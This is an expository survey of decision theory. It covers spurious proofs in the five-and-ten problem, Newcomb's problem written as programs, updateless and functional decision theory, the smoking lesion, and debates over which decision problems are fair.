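
Perhaps counterfactuals are stories that an agent invents in order to choose, rather than facts about the world, which would explain why the agent cannot observe them. Demski and Garrabrant concede that we may be fooling ourselves by the way we set up decision problems. But they say that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do *something* to make decisions, and we still don't understand what it is.

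The spurious proof strengthens this reply. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is also one of the agent's inventions, and acting on it costs the agent $5. So anyone who thinks that agents invent their counterfactuals must still explain which inventions an agent should use. We could at least require that the agent's belief about the action it takes match what happens. But the agent that takes the $5 meets this requirement, since it expects $5 and gets $5. Its mistake is about the $10, and to rule out such mistakes we would need to specify the right belief about an action the agent doesn't take.

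People take the $10 without difficulty, so Konstantin Surkov asked Demski what part of human decision-making is supposed to resist formalisation. In Demski's answer, which the survey repeats, someone knows she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. If she thinks only about the external consequences, she sees that she would have $5. If she also thinks about herself, she may reach an absurd conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because taking the $5 still looks bad. The formal agent is in the reverse position, because its absurd belief is about taking the $10.

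Televan described his own reasoning as "selectively blind" to certain details. When he imagines choosing the worse option, he doesn't notice that someone like him would never choose it. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said the problem is then to formalise the kind of selective blindness that reliably gives good results.

The human example has a limit, though, since people may find the choice easy partly because they know so little about how they themselves work. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that a person without access to their own source code can suppose first that they do one thing and then that they do another without contradicting themselves. Demski and Garrabrant say they use agents that know their own actions because the confusion is easiest to see when everything about the world is known and the agent need only pick the larger sum, not because they worry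 that future machines will have trouble with such knowledge. They also warn that agents with less than perfect knowledge may run into the same problem.

### Restoring the division by hand

A programmer could deliberately make an agent blind in this way by keeping its knowledge of its own code out of its reasoning. Demski agrees that an agent reasoning only about its environment has no trouble with the two bills. But such an agent already has a boundary between itself and the world, and Demski wants a decision theory for agents that have no such boundary and use everything they know.

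A forum post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, describes one way to build in the boundary between agent and world. The agent numbers its decisions. At decision 7, for example, it considers one copy of itself for each available action. Each copy behaves just as the agent does, except that at decision 7 it takes its assigned action without deliberating. If the agent can prove that one of the copies does best, it takes that copy's action. With the two bills, one copy gets $5 and the other gets $10, so the agent takes the $10.

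A commenter explained that this avoids the spurious proof because the agent's real source code is not among the axioms it reasons from. It seemed to the commenter to solve the problem "by reintroducing a cartesian barrier", a boundary like the one that separates a dualistic agent from its world. Another commenter asked how the agent could calculate what a copy in its position would get if the agent's connections with the environment were more complicated.

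A similar post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, puts the hole in the first lines of its program, which define the universe as a function from agents to rewards. An operator called CounterfactuallyDoing takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and returns a new agent that makes that choice in that situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The original agent then looks for proofs about what the universe returns when it contains the new agent. Because the new agent just returns 5 or 10, the original agent can find only sensible proofs.

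A commenter agreed that this works here, but called it basically causal decision theory, because it treats the act as an intervention, a change imposed from outside. The post's author admits that it has a drawback when other agents can read the agent's code. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its cooperation causes the agent to cooperate. Each agent that the operator constructs has a fixed choice, which the opponent's cooperation cannot cause, so the opponent defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent calculates that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects and gets 1, although mutual cooperation would have brought 3. The agent correctly predicts how the opponent would treat a program with a fixed choice, but it is not such a program itself.

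One commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* doubts that these repairs achieve much, arguing that spurious proofs are a problem only for systems that use the logical "implies" in place of a counterfactual "if". Almost any other design would avoid them, the commenter says, so avoiding them is little evidence of a good theory. The post's author replies that the evidential rule also fails when the agent is certain to take the $5, and that the causal rule succeeds only by constructing physically impossible counterfactuals.

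To show why the impossibility matters, the author imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. The demon never finds one, so it should not affect what the agent does. But if the agent imagines its action changing while its past and the laws of physics stay the same, it is imagining a violation and should expect the demon to destroy the universe. The commenter then granted that the five-and-ten problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

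One can also restore the division without noticing. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed that the agent give every action at least an infinitesimal probability and look for a proof that its utility is some particular linear function of those probabilities. Garrabrant replied that this amounts to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they affect nothing else in the world. Whoever makes that promise has constructed a causal counterfactual for the agent.

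Garrabrant's counterexample adds a twin with the same code and the same two bills, and pays both nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they will choose alike, which makes the $10 look better. It ignores proofs about its own action, but not about its twin's. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting results falls back on the $5, and this default makes the proof's conclusion about the twin true. Gurkenglas answered that if both twins have random bits, the agent cannot prove for certain that they will choose alike. Garrabrant complained that the proposal relied on a separation between agent and environment that someone had "snuck in" and could have put in the wrong place.

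Nesov's rule, under which an agent does whatever it can prove it will not do, needs less help of this kind. The agent keeps its own code among its axioms and works out each action's consequences from the world's code, so the programmer does not have to specify what stays fixed, but must still tell the agent which program is its own and which actions to compare. Nesov argued under Slepnev's post that an agent should not know its decision while it is finding out what depends on that decision. He did not think this was really a handicap, since what the agent finds out determines the decision. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* nevertheless calls the rule a hack, because it removes one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. Garrabrant considered replacing it with a proof system that cannot prove what the agent will do, but he did not know how to build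 one and thought Nesov's rule was the place to start.

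## Newcomb's problem as a program: how many places the agent occupies

An outsider can see at once where the hole for the agent belongs in the problem with the two bills. This is much less clear in *Newcomb's problem*, because the world contains a predictor as well as an agent. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time.

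One-boxers point out that an agent that takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one that takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Two-boxers answer that the million is either in the box or not, and that in both cases taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. One-boxers are applying the evidential rule and two-boxers the causal rule. The rules can disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability R, the evidential rule favours one box when R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005.

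### Three programs for one problem

Slepnev's 2010 post on "could" wrote Newcomb's problem as a closed program called world(), in which action 1 means taking the opaque box and action 2 means taking both. The following month, Vladimir Nesov set two variants beside it in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). In outline, the three programs are:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
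    return opaque, plus 1,000 if agent() = 2

world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return opaque, plus 1,000 if agent() = 2

world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return opaque, plus 1,000 if action = 2
```

In world(), the predictor runs the agent's own program, so world() calls agent() twice, once to fill the box and once to choose. In world2(), she runs agent2(), which has different code but always gives the same output as agent(). world3() takes the choice as a parameter, as if it came from a dualistic agent with a controller.

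If we feed the output of agent() into world3(), all three programs return $1,000,000 for an agent that takes one box and $1,000 for an agent that takes both. But if we search for the agent by name, we find it in two places in world() and only one in world2(). In world3(), whoever wrote the problem has already replaced the agent with a single input.

### Where the holes go

The programs give the agent's winnings for each combination of choice and prediction:

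| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we cut a hole only at the action, the prediction stays fixed while we vary the action, so we compare the two entries in a single column. In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If we cut holes at both the action and the prediction, we fill both with the same choice. Only the top-left and bottom-right entries remain, so taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

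One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore agree about the whole table and still disagree about which places in the program the agent occupies. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a paper on game theory, similarly concludes that both camps are rational but start from opposite assumptions. Two-boxers assume that decisions are counterfactually independent of the past, meaning that the past would have been the same if the agent had decided differently.

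The code does not determine which assumption is right, because every way of cutting the holes contradicts part of it. Suppose agent() returns 1. A two-boxer replaces only the second call in world() with 2 and gets $1,001,000. No agent could make world() return that sum, since the same program would have to return 1 on one line and 2 on the next. A one-boxer replaces both calls with 2 and gets $1,000, but this agent's code returns 1, so it cannot return 2 anywhere. The two-boxer can at least describe a physical case in which the agent's machine misfires after the predictor has left, though the one-boxer can reply that a misfire is not a decision.

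### Forgetting about the seams

Nesov argues that the statement of a problem should not specify how the outcome depends on the agent's decision. The parameter in world3(action) correctly shows where the action enters the world, but it can lead the agent to treat that as the only place where its decision matters, hold the output of agent2() fixed and take both boxes. Nesov considers this a mistake because the prediction matters just as much to the outcome.

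Nesov's remedy is to plug in all the parameters. We define a new program, world3′(), as world3(agent()), and then replace each call with the code of the program it calls. Nesov calls this "forgetting about the seams". Nothing in the resulting closed program shows where the agent was, so the agent has to work out for itself everything that depends on its decision.

It may seem that an agent cannot control a program whose code already fixes its output. Nesov answers that the agent does not know this output, and that it can make certain statements true by acting, namely those about its own decision. It therefore looks for a proof of a sentence like this one:

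(agent() = 1 → world2() = 1,000,000) and (agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000)

Nesov calls such a sentence a moral argument, because proving it justifies an action, here taking one box. The half about the action the agent doesn't take is true only because its first part is false, but the other half has content, because the agent's choice also determines what the world program returns.

For world(), the proof is easy, and Slepnev noted that the agent can find it without looking at its own code. For world2(), the agent must also prove that agent2() gives the same output as agent(). If it cannot, it can prove only that taking one box yields $0 or $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000. The method is also vulnerable to spurious proofs unless the agent has a safeguard, such as Nesov's rule of taking any action it proves it will not take.

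When the proof succeeds, the number of times the agent's name appears no longer matters. Nesov remarked in the comments that the action, too, could come from a different but equivalent program, agent3(). The world program would then never call agent(), but an agent that proved the three programs equivalent would still take one box. Nesov calls this *ambient control*, because the agent controls its environment "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere".

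This partly resolves Demski and Garrabrant's difficulty, since nobody has to mark where the agent's action enters the program. But the procedure is not neutral between one-boxers and two-boxers. It treats a proof that the prediction matches the action the same way as a proof that the agent receives the money it takes, so an agent that relies on such proofs will always count the prediction among the things that depend on its choice. A two-boxer can object that the agent acts only at the parameter in world3(action), and that Nesov removed this relevant fact along with the parameter.

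### Updateless decision theory

Nesov credits earlier work for much of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a decision might control the world through more places than the agent's actual location, which led others to look for the right set of dependencies to write into each problem. Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, first described an agent that infers these dependencies for itself in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a proposal that later became known as *updateless decision theory*.

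Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. Every program that calls S with input X will then receive Y, and Dai calls the results the *computational consequences* of the choice. In world(), they include the contents of the opaque box. The choice also has *logical consequences*, which reach programs that never call S but call something logically related to it, such as agent2() or a program that always returns the first bit of S's output.

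S has a list of programs that its universe might be and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, it estimates how likely the programs are to run in various ways if it returns that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai leaves these estimates to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", and says that how to handle uncertainty about mathematics is an open problem. Yet solving Newcomb's problem depends mostly on this component, because it must judge whether the predictor's program would give a different answer if S did. Updateless decision theory therefore specifies how the agent should use a function from outputs to outcomes, but not how to obtain one. Slepnev's search for proofs was a first explicit way to obtain such a function. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, to whom Dai had explained the idea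 of a mathematical intuition module, had come to think that it could not work. In their view, proving that it did would require assuming that the module behaves far better than human mathematical intuition.

The name "updateless" refers to how the agent treats its observations. Dai illustrates this with *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Nesov introduced earlier in 2009. An agent with $100 learns that a fair coin has landed heads, and a predictor asks it for the $100. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided she predicted that it would pay on heads.

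An ordinary agent would rule out tails and keep its money, but Dai's agent still counts both branches. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. Its response to heads also occurs in the tails branch, inside the predictor's calculation, even though the agent knows the coin landed heads.

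### Exact copies

The predictor can also be another agent with a choice of her own. The two like-minded people who had to cooperate or defect in separate rooms were in this situation, which is called the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the same sums as Newcomb's problem:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

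The table shows one player's winnings, and the other player has the same table with the roles reversed. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and the twin's choice corresponds to the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two problems differ only in inessential details. In both, the agent gets the million only if a more or less reliable replica of the agent's decision process, run by someone else, produces a certain result.

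If the twins are exact copies with the same inputs, we can write the game as a program with two calls to agent(). Under Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory*, the player treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Because her twin computes the same function, she assumes that her twin will choose as she does, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, she treats the predictor's accurate model of her as a twin inside the predictor's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and this model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. When she considers each choice, she assumes that the model makes the same one, so she takes one box.

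Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction between a type and its tokens to explain how functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory. For example, the word "noon" contains two tokens of the letter type "o". A causal decision theorist imagines changing the token "my action is a", while a functional decision theorist imagines changing the type. In world(), this is the difference between changing the result of one call to agent() and changing what agent() returns wherever it runs.

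The main drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the player must reason about what would follow if a function had an output it cannot have, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They consider letting her imagine running a different function instead. But the predictor modelled her actual function, so she would still have to imagine every prediction changing to fit the substitute. Meulemans and colleagues call such reasoning the theory's most problematic element, and their evidential agent does not use it.

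### Approximate copies

Real people are never exact copies of each other, and a predictor's model of somebody usually contains errors. Demski and Garrabrant describe the five-and-ten problem as cutting a single "you-shaped piece" out of the world, whereas in Newcomblike problems several pieces are only approximately you-shaped. They mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control drops off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they leave open how this would work.

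The evidential rule does give an answer, because it treats resemblance as evidence. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates how much evidence a player's choice provides about a stranger from the same population. Suppose her knowledge of such people amounts to having seen 20 of them play, of whom 10 cooperated. Counting her own choice as one more observation, she puts the probability that the stranger cooperates at 11/21 if she cooperates and 10/21 if she defects. The difference is worth about $47,600, far more than the $1,000 she gives up by cooperating. Its value falls below $1,000 only once her knowledge amounts to about 1,000 observations, evenly split.

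A partial resemblance is harder to represent with holes, because evidence comes in degrees, but we can only replace a piece of code or leave it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in the predictor's model weaken the dependence without removing it, just as one calculator remains a good guide to another even though a cosmic ray might strike either. This is plausible if the predictor has a faulty copy of the agent, but a predictor can succeed without one.

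Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might use church membership lists, library records or even bowling scores, and is right 80 per cent of the time. The evidential rule still favours one box, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for two. But the predictor's program contains nothing like agent(), so changing the agent's output would change only the agent's action. Neal thinks functional decision theory must then either recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, or require the agent to imagine that the earlier participants, whose choices the predictor learned from, had also chosen differently, a hypothesis he finds extravagant.

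### Only one act is the agent's own

Causal decision theorists accept that the world may contain copies and models of the agent, but they deny that the actions of these copies and models are the agent's own. On their view, the prediction is a fact about the past, and the twin's choice belongs to the twin, however similar the two players are. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever she saw there.

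The case for taking both boxes is most intuitive when both are transparent and the predictor has put $1 million in one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other after seeing both full. Under functional decision theory, an agent who sees the million should still leave the $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that the rational choice is to take both because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who choose this way leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the predictor's reasoning also includes the agent's response to two full boxes, so an agent that would take both will almost never see the million.

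An older version of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* objects that causal decision theory leaves the deciding agent out of its model of the world and treats the agent's action as uncaused, as in dualist theories of free will. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes some of the action's causes. In this model, the action has no effect on the earlier prediction, but the decision theory the agent follows can affect both.

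Another place for a hole is the choice of which decision theory people learn. Suppose a policy-maker could teach everyone either evidential or causal decision theory before the predictor examines them. Teaching the causal theory gains each person $1,000 from the transparent box. If it also raises the probability of a two-box prediction by Δ, it costs each person Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better choice only when Δ is less than 0.001. A person already facing the boxes cannot make this choice, because the predictor has already examined their theory.

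Neal shows that a causal decision theorist can consider only one act and still recommend taking one box, if the agent does not know which place it occupies. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too and cannot tell that it is a simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if the agent is the real person, and gains the real person $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500. Two agents make this decision, so together they gain $999,000, the same difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000 that we get by cutting both holes.

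The argument works only if the simulation cares how much money the real person gets. If the simulation doesn't care, Neal agrees that the causal rule recommends taking both boxes. He also limits the argument to human beings, because a predictor could copy a computer program exactly, and it is unclear whether two identical runs of a conscious program would be two conscious beings or one. It is therefore also unclear whether the program should be uncertain about which run it is.

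Neal also gives a case in which the real person and the simulations follow the same rule but may act differently. The predictor runs three simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make. The real person and the simulations all choose at random, with the same probabilities. The best rule is to take one box with probability of about 0.99983. On average this earns eight cents more than always taking one box, because the real person occasionally takes both boxes when most of the simulations have taken one box.

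## The smoking lesion: agents that do not fit the problem they are put into

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential rule and functional decision theory both recommend taking one box. They give different advice in the *smoking lesion* problem, a standard argument against the evidential rule. In this problem, smoking is harmless. Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people only because an undetectable lesion, a patch of damaged tissue, causes both the cancer and a tendency to smoke. The question is whether someone who would enjoy smoking should smoke.

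Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. We can add an invented population of 1,000 people, in which everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does.

| | Has the lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not smoke | 40 | 760 | 800 |

A smoker has the lesion with probability 160/200 = 0.8, and a non-smoker with probability 40/800 = 0.05. The evidential rule values smoking at 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000 and refraining at 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, so it recommends refraining. Under the causal rule, the chance of escaping cancer is 0.8 whether or not the person smokes, because 800 of the 1,000 people have no lesion. Smoking is then worth $801,000 and refraining $800,000, so the causal rule recommends smoking.

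Most philosophers think the causal rule is right here, since refraining gives up $1,000 and protects nobody. The *tickle defence* is one reply on behalf of the evidential rule. Suppose the lesion works by giving people a craving, which a person can notice in herself. Among people with the craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers, so smoking would give her no further evidence that she has it, and the evidential rule would allow her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following a version of the rule built on this defence would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

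### If everyone follows the evidential rule

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski (2017) objects that the problem is ill-posed. The problem assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but people who follow the evidential rule are not inclined to smoke, with or without the lesion.

Suppose all 1,000 people consult the table and follow the evidential rule. Nobody smokes, so the table no longer describes them, and the probability of having the lesion given that one smokes becomes 0/0. To avoid dividing by zero, suppose that one person in a hundred smokes by accident, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 2 people with the lesion and 8 without it smoke. A smoker has the lesion with probability 2/10 = 0.2, and so does a non-smoker, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Under the evidential rule, smoking is now worth $801,000 and refraining $800,000, so everyone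 should smoke. Once they all do, a smoker still has the lesion with probability 0.2, so they can keep smoking. This outcome is consistent, but it lacks the correlation between smoking and the lesion that made the problem interesting.

The correlation between the lesion and smoking could survive if the lesion caused people to smoke by accident. But then they would be smoking despite their decision, and the problem is about what to decide.

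One evidential theorist among ordinary people barely changes the table, but it isn't clear that the table applies to her. If she reliably follows the rule and it tells her to refrain, she will refrain whether or not she has the lesion, so her refraining is no evidence that she is healthy.

### Scoring agents from outside

In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* (2020), Chris Leong, another contributor to LessWrong, avoids the inconsistency by separating two ways of using a decision theory. In an *embedded* problem, an agent applies the theory to its own choice and knows that it does. The agent uses the theory to compare its options, but the theory is also a fact about the world, because it is evidence about what the agent, its copies and other followers of the theory will do. In an *external* problem, someone outside uses the theory to score agents that need not follow it.

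An evidential theorist can thus study the 1,000 people in the table from the outside, as an insurer might. They don't follow the evidential rule that she follows, so her theory does not disturb the correlation. She finds that smokers end up with $201,000 on average and non-smokers with $950,000. Leong takes the same outside view of Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent always takes one box, so it makes little sense to ask what it would have won by taking both. But an outsider can use updateless decision theory to score a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and agents of both kinds can exist.

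This makes the smoking lesion consistent again, but we still have to choose which score to use. A causal theorist studying the same people would compare their average payoff if someone made them all smoke, $801,000, with their average payoff if someone stopped them all from smoking, $800,000. Both theorists have calculated correctly. Leong counts a method of constructing counterfactuals among the tools the outsider brings to the problem, so the outsider must choose a method before scoring anybody.

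The external score may also be useless as advice. If one of the 1,000 people reads the insurer's figures and adopts the evidential rule, she no longer decides the way that produced those figures. If everyone adopts it, there are no smokers left, and the figures no longer apply to anyone.

### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski tried to repair the problem so that evidential agents could actually face it. In his version, there are equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense, and both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate what to do, but it cannot inspect that function or watch itself calculating, so it can learn which type it is only from its actions. The robots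 also smoke at random with a small probability.

Smoke-lovers that follow the evidential rule cannot all smoke, because smoking would then be a strong sign of being on the hunter's list. They also cannot smoke only as often as the other robots, because smoking would then be no sign at all and they would prefer to smoke. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the balance is reached when smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the rest, for example in 1.5 per cent of cases against 1 per cent. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 0.6. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 and refraining at about −0.5 × 100 = −50, so it is indifferent.

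Nearly all the smoke-lovers therefore refrain from smoking, but the hunter destroys them anyway, leaving them with −100. Under the causal rule, they would have smoked and ended up with −90. The correlation holds here even though every robot follows the evidential rule, so the objection to the original problem does not apply.

Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, and another commenter argued that this, rather than the evidential rule, causes the trouble. A smoke-lover's calculation allows that it may not be a smoke-lover, but still counts a smoke-lover's pleasure in that case. If it averaged over both utility functions, both types would calculate the same thing, and their actions would not be evidence of their type. The commenter also found payoffs that make the causal rule fail. Suppose the robots don't mind being destroyed, and a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking but, if it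 survives, becomes ill and loses 100. Smoke-lovers never survive, so they should smoke. But a causal smoke-lover that gives itself an even chance of being on the list values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains.

### Adding up the winnings

Yudkowsky and Soares use the original problem, without robots, to argue for functional decision theory. Under this theory, the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision because the predictor has modelled her decision function. The lesion does not model anything, so her chance of having it stays the same whatever she decides, and she smokes.

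They support this distinction by pointing out that even a causal theorist would respond differently in the two cases if offered a chance to bind herself in advance. She would gladly bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, because that makes the million more likely, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer develops, because that would not make her any safer.

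They then imagine an agent that faces Newcomb's problem followed by the smoking lesion, and compare theories by how much their followers win on average. With the earlier figures for Newcomb's problem and the population above, the comparison comes out like this:

| Theory followed | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $11,000 | $801,000 | $812,000 |
| Evidential | $990,000 | $800,000 | $1,790,000 |
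| Functional | $990,000 | $801,000 | $1,791,000 |

The smoking lesion column assumes that one in five followers of every theory has the lesion. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* denies this, arguing that evidential theorists come out ahead because they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. That could happen if we surveyed people who had chosen their own theories and the lesion had influenced their choice, but not if we assigned the theories at random, because a fifth of each group would then have the lesion.

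In *Success-First Decision Theories*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) in effect favours random assignment. Greene treats each decision problem as an imaginary experiment whose conditions match the agent's beliefs. The smoker believes that neither her act nor her decision theory affects the lesion, so in the experiment an independent process must determine who has it. If her theory did affect it, Greene says, she would face a version of Newcomb's problem.

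### Fair problems

A comparison of decision theories by their winnings depends heavily on which problems it includes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is terrible advice, but its followers will get rich if a predictor rewards them and no one else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that functional decision theory is superior only in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

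One of their unfair problems has a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if she predicts that it follows evidential decision theory. Suppose she also offers every agent a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and they all take the $10. The evidential agent leaves with $1,000,010, and the causal and functional agents leave with $10 each. Neither of them could have got the million by taking the $5 instead. If the mind reader pays causal agents instead, the causal agent leaves with the most money, even though every agent makes the same choice as before. Without a fairness condition, we could make any theory win by choosing who gets the money.

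In the notation used earlier for the two bills, a fair problem is a function U(a) that takes an action. The mind reader's problem is U(theory, a), and the extra million depends entirely on the theory. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason for taking it.

They admit that the condition is hard to state exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anybody who takes the same action as the copy. The functional agent always loses, but agents that follow other theories may win. The problem seems unfair even though the punishment depends only on the action taken.

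*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to build such a problem for any decision theory, here called XDT. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that whoever sets up the boxes works out what XDT recommends, leaves the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise puts $2,000 inside.

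- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and an agent that takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and an agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, and an agent that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT and better than some.

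Whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows. Every agent finds the same boxes with the same contents, and its winnings depend only on which one it takes. So the problem passes the test that the mind reader's problem fails, but XDT still loses.

Skalse considers the reply that an XDT agent and a rival in front of these boxes do not face the same problem. They have the same surroundings and see the same things, but if each knows its own theory, their beliefs differ. The XDT agent can infer that the opaque box contains money only if it is not going to take that box, but its rival cannot infer this about itself. If two agents face the same problem only when their beliefs match, the counterexample fails. But Skalse notes that this standard also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An evidential and a causal theorist who know their own theories can predict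 their own choices and infer what is in the opaque box, so their beliefs differ too. Demski found the same difficulty in the smoking lesion. An agent knows things about itself that cannot be included in a description of the problem written before anyone chose the agent.

### Does winning show that a choice is rational?

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that comparing winnings does not settle what is rational, even when the problems are fair. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that the result depends on how we measure success. One example is blackmail, for which Yudkowsky and Soares supply figures. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time. Agents disposed to pay are always blackmailed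 and lose $1,000, while agents disposed to refuse are rarely blackmailed and lose an average of $900 (0.0009 × $1,000,000). Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, and would recommend paying only if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

Among agents who have received the letter, however, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Schwarz thinks this comparison is more relevant for someone holding the letter: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." An engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime has reason to consider how often it will receive such letters. But Schwarz denies that this makes refusing the right choice for an agent who has one. He adds that the engineer could get similar results from a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

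Schwarz also doubts that the fairness condition is neutral. It requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour, and decision theorists disagree about what depends on behaviour. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the winnings also depend on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent does not control. A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed avoiding such disputes by writing decision theories and problems as programs. A theory would take a problem and return a strategy, and a problem would take a strategy and return a score. Schwarz replied that someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. In the smoking lesion, for instance, whoever writes the scoring program must decide whether to keep the rate of the lesion fixed when the strategy changes.

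Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a variant called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she detected that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Agents who would take both in the original problem get $1,001,000, and agents who would take one get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition excludes this case because the money depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original, since the demon rewards a disposition in both. A commenter replied that people often reward trustworthiness, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish it are rare. This gives a reason to expect one-boxers to do better in practice, but it does not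 make Newcomb's Revenge unfair.

Greene gives the strongest reply to the objection that winning is irrelevant to rationality. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality were another handicap. If we give a group of agents the same goals and remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, those who do best are plausibly the most rational.

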